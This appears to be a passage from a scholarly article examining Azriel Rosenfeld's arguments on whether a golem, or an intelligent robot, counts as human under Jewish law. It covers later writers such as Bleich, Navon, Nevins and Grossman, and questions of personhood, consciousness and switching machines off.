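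Rosenfeld also cited less favourable authorities. The *Darkhei Teshuvah*, a legal commentary by Zvi Hirsch Shapira, considers whether meat is kosher if a golem slaughters the animal while others watch. Shapira first thought that it might be. He reasoned that a golem could not be wholly outside the category of "man", since rabbis had seriously discussed counting one in a minyan, and that meat slaughtered by a deaf-mute under supervision is kosher. He then found a passage by Isaiah Horowitz, known as the Shelah, about Joseph's brothers in Genesis. In this passage, the brothers use the Book of Creation to make a female and play with her. Joseph mistakes her for a woman born in the ordinary way and reports them to their father for fornication. Horowitz defended the brothers, arguing that such a creature is not in the category of "man" in any respect.

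Rosenfeld concluded from this that opinion was divided about *unintelligent* golems. But Horowitz did not say that the female was unintelligent. Joseph mistook her for a human being, and Horowitz contrasted her with a woman "born of man and woman". His reason seems to be her origin, which Rosenfeld had said nobody gave as a reason.

Joseph Rosen (1858–1936) certainly relied on the golem's origin in his responsa, the *Zafenat Paneah*. He held that something made with the Book of Creation is neither man nor animal and that the commandments do not apply to it. Bleich remarks that, taken literally, this would permit cutting a golem's hair on the Sabbath. Rosenfeld replied that Rosen's reasoning would not cover a golem made by natural means, which might therefore be human. He thought this confirmed his earlier conclusions, but it is at most compatible with them. His reply also depends on distinguishing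 golems by how they were made, which he had argued in 1966 the law had little ground for doing.

The golems in the literature are made of dust, so it should not matter whether an artificial man is biological or mechanical. A child of human parents is human whatever its shape, so perhaps shape does not matter for a manufactured being either. Rosenfeld concluded that "even an intelligent computer could be halakhically human".

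### Whether "virtually all the authorities" agree

Rosenfeld also wrote in 1977 that "virtually all the authorities" agree that an intelligent golem, if anyone could create one, would be human in all respects. Bleich's article, which sorts the opinions about golems into four views, can be used to check this claim. The last column below adds what each view implies for an intelligent golem.

| Status of a golem | Who held this view | If the golem were intelligent |
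|---|---|---|
| The same as an animal | Abraham Azulai, Emden, possibly Ashkenazi | Not addressed |
| Human in every sense | Zadok ha-Kohen | Human |
| Human only if it can speak | Eidels, Leiner | Human |
| Not a living creature at all | Rosen | Not addressed |

Bleich mentions a fifth view, that of the sixteenth-century kabbalist Moses Cordovero, who ranked the golem above the animals. Bleich says this view makes no legal difference.

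Three of these authorities support Rosenfeld's view that a golem with reason would be human. Leiner says so explicitly, and Eidels implies it, though he doubts that Rava, at least, could make such a creature. Zadok ha-Kohen, a nineteenth-century Hasidic rabbi who reported that his argument came to him in a dream, thought that even Rava's golem was human. He assumed that it could reason although it could not speak, and that it was destroyed because golems keep growing until they are dangerous. Elijah of Chelm is supposed to have destroyed his golem for that reason. Bleich writes that it is "possible, but not demonstrable" that the other authorities would accept a golem with reason as human. "Virtually all" is therefore inaccurate, since only a few of the authorities support this view and most never considered an intelligent golem.

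Rosenfeld does not discuss some rulings on artificial animals that weigh against treating a robot as human. Horowitz held that a calf made with the Book of Creation needs no ritual slaughter. Malbim, a nineteenth-century commentator, held that one may eat its meat with milk, and used this to explain how Abraham could serve his angelic visitors both. Such a calf presumably looks and tastes like any other, but the laws about calves do not apply to it. If a calf must be born of a cow for those laws to apply, it is hard to see why a robot could count as human without being born of a human mother. Rosenfeld's best reply would be that these calves, like Rosen's golem, were made supernaturally.

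Bleich thinks that species normally depends on birth. He cites a saying attributed to the Talmudist Chaim Soloveitchik that a horse is a horse because its mother was a horse, not because of its characteristics. Bleich was concerned with human clones, which are human by this rule, but the rule gives a robot no species. He allows that the first human beings, who had no human mother, were human because of the attributes they received at the Creation, and a robot would need the same exception to count as human.

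### Copies and switching off

Rosenfeld's 1977 essay treats the software of machines that did qualify as he had treated recordings of people. If someone creates several artificial intelligences by loading the same program into several identical computers, each is legally a distinct individual. Ten such computers could seemingly make up a minyan if they were otherwise eligible, though Rosenfeld does not say so.

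He added that if we turn off such a computer, "one could say that we have 'killed' it", even though a perfect recording of its program still exists. He compared this to the death of a man whose recording survives.

The comparison works well for a machine that someone destroys and replaces with a copy, but less well for one that is switched off with its memory intact and can start again where it stopped. A switched-off machine is closer to the frozen man in Rosenfeld's 1967 essay, and in 1977 he still thought that the law might not regard a frozen man as dead if doctors could revive him. He noted that the criteria of death for a computer would have to be very different from those for people, since a computer has no breath or heartbeat, but he did not propose any.

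## How later writers have used and disputed the argument

Later writers on Judaism and artificial intelligence have returned to most of Rosenfeld's questions, but few of them cite him. Mois Navon, a computer engineer with a doctorate in Jewish philosophy, uses his work the most. In *The Moral Status of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Navon lists both of Rosenfeld's essays among modern readings of the golem story that he thinks are mistaken, because he thinks the story rules out people making a being with a human mind. Navon's 2025 chapter on personhood cites only the 1977 essay, mainly for the conjecture that the limits on golem-making may not bind modern technology. Navon does not address Rosenfeld's central argument in either discussion of the golem, which is that the rabbis excluded the golem because it lacked intelligence, not because it lacked parents.

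*Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Thought* (2024), a chapter in the *Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, lists the 1966 essay in its bibliography.

Two other writers discuss many of the same questions without drawing on Rosenfeld. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, asks whether an artificial agent could count as a person, or even as a Jew. Unlike Rosenfeld's essays, this paper is a responsum, and the Conservative movement's law committee approved it by eighteen votes to none. Nevins relies on Scholem, Sherwin and the historian Moshe Idel in his survey of the golem literature, and leaves Rosenfeld out. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, writes that he knows of little rabbinic literature on the subject and singles out Nevins's paper. He discusses the legal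 status of artificial people at length but never mentions Rosenfeld, although *Tradition* had published two essays on that topic.

Nevins and Grossman both draw on Ashkenazi and Emden, and Grossman also draws on Leiner, so Rosenfeld had probably found the texts that matter. But their choice of sources doesn't independently support his conclusion, because all three writers are reasoning from the same few pages.

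### Whether conversation shows a mind

Rosenfeld defined an intelligent machine by its ability to converse, and because it could converse, he thought it would have fared better with Rabbi Zeira than the golem did. Navon thinks conversation proves much less. He defines a person as a being with a human soul, which he equates with human-level consciousness. By this he means the ability to think about one's own thoughts as well as to have experiences. In his example, a dog can think about a bone, but a person eating a steak can also wonder why he is eating it and what that means for the cow. He thinks current language models lack any such inner life, however well they talk.

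Large language models can talk well enough to pass for people, at least briefly. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) report a randomised experiment in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had been told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

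This comfortably meets Turing's prediction about five-minute conversations, but not Rosenfeld's condition, which sets no time limit. No experiment of fixed length could show that a machine meets that condition. Even if skilled interrogators had weeks instead of minutes, experimenters could report only that no one had identified the machine so far.

If conversation is not enough, Navon has to explain why Rabbi Zeira used it on the golem. Perhaps Zeira could sense by supernatural means whether the golem had the *potential* to speak, which would also explain how he avoided killing a mute person. Or perhaps, as Leiner thought, he already knew that his colleagues had made the golem and spoke to it only to confirm this. Engineers cannot apply a supernatural test, and under the second explanation the conversation was hardly a test. Either way, Rosenfeld cannot assume that Zeira would have spared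 a robot simply because it could answer him.

The older texts partly support Rosenfeld. Rashi's phrase, "intelligence and speech", does not mention inner experience. Navon draws on other commentators to add it, such as Nachmanides, who began his account of the soul with sentience. But Navon also concedes that soul and consciousness do not always go together. In his view, an infant with anencephaly or a patient in an irreversible coma still has a human soul, without any perceptible consciousness. If so, it takes a further argument to show that a conscious machine must have a soul.

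Replying to religious critics in 1950, Turing suggested that God might give a machine a soul. He wrote that people who built thinking machines would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Navon notes that this is close to the view of Abulafia, the medieval commentator whom Rosenfeld cited on whether a golem could speak. On Navon's reading, Abulafia held that no one can draw down a soul but that God will grant one to a golem if its maker is perfectly righteous.

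Nevins is sceptical for a related reason. He discusses a proposal by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano for a computer that would describe its own awareness much as people do, because it would have similar information about itself. Nevins doubts that such reports would make the machine a person. The same doubt applies to Rosenfeld's robot when it claims to have an immortal soul.

Navon applies the rule in Jewish law that anyone in doubt about a biblical commandment must take the stricter course. Navon concludes that once there is reasonable doubt about whether a machine has human-level consciousness, people must treat it fully as a person, because otherwise they risk murder, enslavement and cruelty.

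Rosenfeld had noted a limit to similar reasoning in 1966. Later authorities said they were not experts in judging forms, and he remarked that this let them count a child with an animal's face as human only where doing so made the law stricter. A robot whose humanity was in doubt might then be protected from destruction but unable to complete a minyan, since counting it would be the lenient course.

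The rule is less helpful when protecting the machine means a loss for a human being. Navon warns that people who take mindless machines for persons may divert resources to them, or even sacrifice human beings for them. If a hospital in a power cut can run either a ventilator or a possibly conscious computer, either choice risks killing, and "be strict" does not determine which to switch off. Navon also leaves open how much doubt is reasonable, and the rule's practical effect depends almost entirely on that.

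### Persons and human beings

The nearest thing to a revised list of Rosenfeld's criteria came from John Loike and Moshe Tendler, in a 2003 article in *Tradition* that aimed to secure the status of human clones. As Navon reports it, they found three marks of a human being:

1. It formed within a human being or was born from one.
2. It shows moral intelligence.
3. It can produce offspring with a human being.

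They conjectured that any one of these is enough. They also read the first broadly, so a clone grown entirely in an incubator would satisfy it as long as its cells came from a human.

The third criterion helps with Rosenfeld's hardest case, the baby from synthetic sperm and egg, which could presumably grow up and have children with someone else. It would therefore be human, and parentage could remain a test for everyone else. A robot cannot qualify this way, so it could be human only through moral intelligence, which Navon explains as the ability to tell good from evil, the knowledge Adam acquired in Genesis.

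Navon thinks a conscious machine would be a person of another species, not a human being. In his terms, a person needs only a human soul, while a human being also needs a human biological body. The machine would have the moral duties of a human being and deserve the same consideration, but it could not marry one. Navon notes as an anomaly that Loike and Tendler would call a being with moral intelligence human. Their view is closer to Rosenfeld's than Navon's is, though they require a moral capacity where Rosenfeld required conversation. The two criteria might be hard to tell apart in practice, since a machine that talked exactly like a human being would also discuss right and wrong like one.

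Navon and Rosenfeld disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Rosenfeld's practical test was whether killing the creature is murder, and Navon thinks killing a conscious machine would be murder. By that test, Navon's non-human person is already human under halakha. They would still have to settle whether it could marry or count toward a minyan, which Rosenfeld did not claim the murder test decided.

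Navon also repeats one of Rosenfeld's overstatements. He writes that even the authorities who denied human status to anything not born of a mother would accept a being with a human soul as a person. He bases this claim on Bleich, but Bleich had called it possible but not demonstrable.

Nevins suggests that a person is someone who relates to himself and others with responsibility and reciprocity. He also counts as persons those who cannot do this, whether temporarily or permanently, because they belong to a class of beings who can. He says machines "currently" have no sense of self, obligation or guilt, so they do not qualify. He understands Ashkenazi to say that a person is whoever is born to a person, and he finds this reductive.

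Engineers could in principle answer Nevins's first objection, that machines lack feelings of obligation and guilt, by building a machine that had them. But Nevins also writes that people can manufacture intelligence and not the soul, and that without a soul artificial life is "never quite real". Nothing engineers built would answer this second objection. Nevins supports the first by describing what machines lack, but mostly just asserts the second. Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi whom Grossman quotes, says more bluntly that the accepted religious position is that no one will ever create artificial intelligence on a human level. He adds that intelligence is only part of what makes someone human.

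Rosenfeld had expected the robot to claim free will, and Grossman cites a medieval source more favourable to that claim. Gersonides, a fourteenth-century philosopher, held that free will necessarily accompanies intelligence, and Grossman infers that he would have credited a truly intelligent machine with it. It is less clear whether such a machine would have an evil inclination. Gersonides thought that human beings choose badly because they are made of matter as well as mind, while the heavenly intelligences freely choose the good every time. A computer is also made of matter, and Grossman does not claim to know whether it would choose badly as humans do or always choose the good.

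### Whether anyone should build such a machine

Rosenfeld ended the 1966 essay by defending the research against people who thought that building intelligent machines or synthesising life was a serious sin, an attempt to compete with God like the Tower of Babel. He granted that this motive existed behind the Iron Curtain, but denied that research in the West was usually anti-religious. He also cited two commentaries on Rava's golem. One calls making it improper, but for a reason that applies only to people who invoke divine aid directly. The other begins, "It is entirely permissible." He closed with a verse of Psalms in which God sees the speaker's unformed self, in Hebrew his *golem*, and wrote: "Let us build our golems in the sight of God."

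This addresses objections to the builders' motives, but it does little to address worries about what happens if the builders succeed. For example, Rosenfeld expected his robot to demand union hours but did not ask whether anyone would be entitled to put it to work.

Navon does ask, and his answer is no. Making a conscious being in order to serve people is slavery, and designing it for service would deprive it of the freedom to pursue the highest human good, which Maimonides, following Jeremiah, took to be knowing God and imitating his mercy and justice. Navon then asks whether people may make conscious machines simply as friends, partners or children. He concludes that Jewish law forbids this as well, and argues from the golem story as follows:

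- Rava's remark that the righteous could create a world is a hypothesis, and the golem is his experiment. It fails, because the golem cannot speak.
- Rashi explains "righteous" as wholly free of sin, and Ecclesiastes teaches that no one is. The Talmud therefore preserves the story in order to lay the hypothesis to rest.
- Zeira destroys the golem, and the recorded act of a great rabbi can establish law.
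- The Talmud later declares it permissible to create a calf, as two rabbis did, but never says this of a man.

Navon extends the prohibition to all humanity. Because no one has a reliable test for consciousness, he would ban even attempts to develop conscious robots.

The argument's weak point is that Zeira never explains himself. Grossman thinks the passage supports both sides, since Rava and the makers of the calf evidently approved of such experiments and Zeira evidently did not want this one to continue. Azulai suggested that Zeira was afraid the golem would do harm. Zadok ha-Kohen shared that fear but concluded that one may make such a creature for a particular need and should return it to dust immediately afterwards. The calf does not add much either. Navon concedes that the Talmud mentions the calf again only when sorting permitted from forbidden kinds of magic, so the omission of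 the man there may mean nothing.

The rule Navon draws from the story concerns conscious beings *in human form*, so the story doesn't obviously apply to Rosenfeld's robot, which may be a cabinet with a teletype. Navon's case for a ban is stronger where he leaves Zeira aside and points out that people might create a being capable of suffering and be unable to tell that they had.

### Whether the golem is the right precedent

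Jewish Link objects that the golem passages are stories no one has to take literally. This objection applies to Navon's ban at least as much as to Rosenfeld's argument. Navon can cite Asher ben Yehiel, a medieval authority who gave legal weight to anything in the Talmud, but he also quotes Yechezkel Landau, who thought the stories were mainly there to teach ethics. Nevins defends using the stories because some of the greatest legal authorities took the golem seriously. Several of them were mystics as well as jurists, so he argues that a modern reader who discards the mystical material is applying a distinction they did not make.

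Later writers have strengthened one of Rosenfeld's arguments. He answered Joseph Rosen by distinguishing golems that people make supernaturally from those they make by natural means, but he had little authority for the distinction. Grossman and Navon both cite Menachem Meiri (1249–1310), who wrote that books of natural science allow for creating living things without sexual reproduction, and that doing so is permissible because nothing natural counts as sorcery. According to Navon, Meiri also held that the Talmud's rule about miraculously created things does not extend to things created naturally.

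Asher Weiss, a leading contemporary authority, went further in discussing laboratory-grown meat, calling a thing's method of creation "entirely irrelevant" to its status. That view would defeat both the argument from the calves that needed no slaughter and Ashkenazi's argument about the womb. On the practical question, however, Weiss finds Meiri's claim baffling and denies that science can create life at all. Grossman is unconvinced by this denial, which relies largely on a midrash that all the people in the world could not put a soul into a gnat.

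Rosenfeld took the golem to be non-biological, which makes it a good precedent for a computer. Navon thinks it was flesh, since its makers used the same dust and letter combinations that produced Adam, and since the Bible places the soul in the blood. If he is right, the golem is closer to an android than to a robot. He does not press the point, because he thinks a being's consciousness matters rather than its material.

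A different precedent may fit present machines better. Yosef Engel (1859–1919) wrote that a being made with the *Book of Creation* should have the status of a Canaanite slave, a category of non-Jewish slave in biblical and rabbinic law. Navon applies this only to machines without consciousness. He thinks such a machine has "the moral status of a toaster", but that people who are rude to something so humanlike will grow rude to each other. He therefore recommends treating it with the mercy that Maimonides required of slave-owners, while keeping an owner's distance. The model is uncomfortable, but it separates how people should behave towards a machine from what the machine is. Rosenfeld's choice between human and not human leaves little room for that distinction.

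Grossman suggests that the slave analogy might exempt the owner of an intelligent machine from liability for damage it does. In the Mishnah an owner must pay for damage done by his ox but not by his slave, because a slave has understanding and could burn a neighbour's grain just to ruin his master. Grossman recognises that if no one had to pay, there would be little incentive to make the machines safe. He thinks that rabbis could respond by imposing liability for the sake of public order, as they have sometimes done elsewhere.

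In the *Oxford Journal of Law and Religion* in 2020, Nachshon (Sean) Goltz, John Zeleznikow and Tracey Dowdeswell argued that the danger of granting robots moral personhood comes from its effect on people, not from the robots' lack of a soul or feelings. People become less capable of acting as responsible persons when they hand their choices to machines. This objection would hold even if Rosenfeld interpreted every text correctly.

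*Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Thought* is the most sceptical of the legal approach, calling it enticing but perhaps not very fruitful. The chapter sees more promise in distinguishing human value from human uniqueness. It argues that Jewish sources generally keep the two apart, so people could regard an AI as a person, "if we so choose", without making human beings worth any less. Rosenfeld would probably have objected to the word "choose", because he thought the texts already implied an answer that a careful reader could find, whereas the chapter's reading of them allows more than one.
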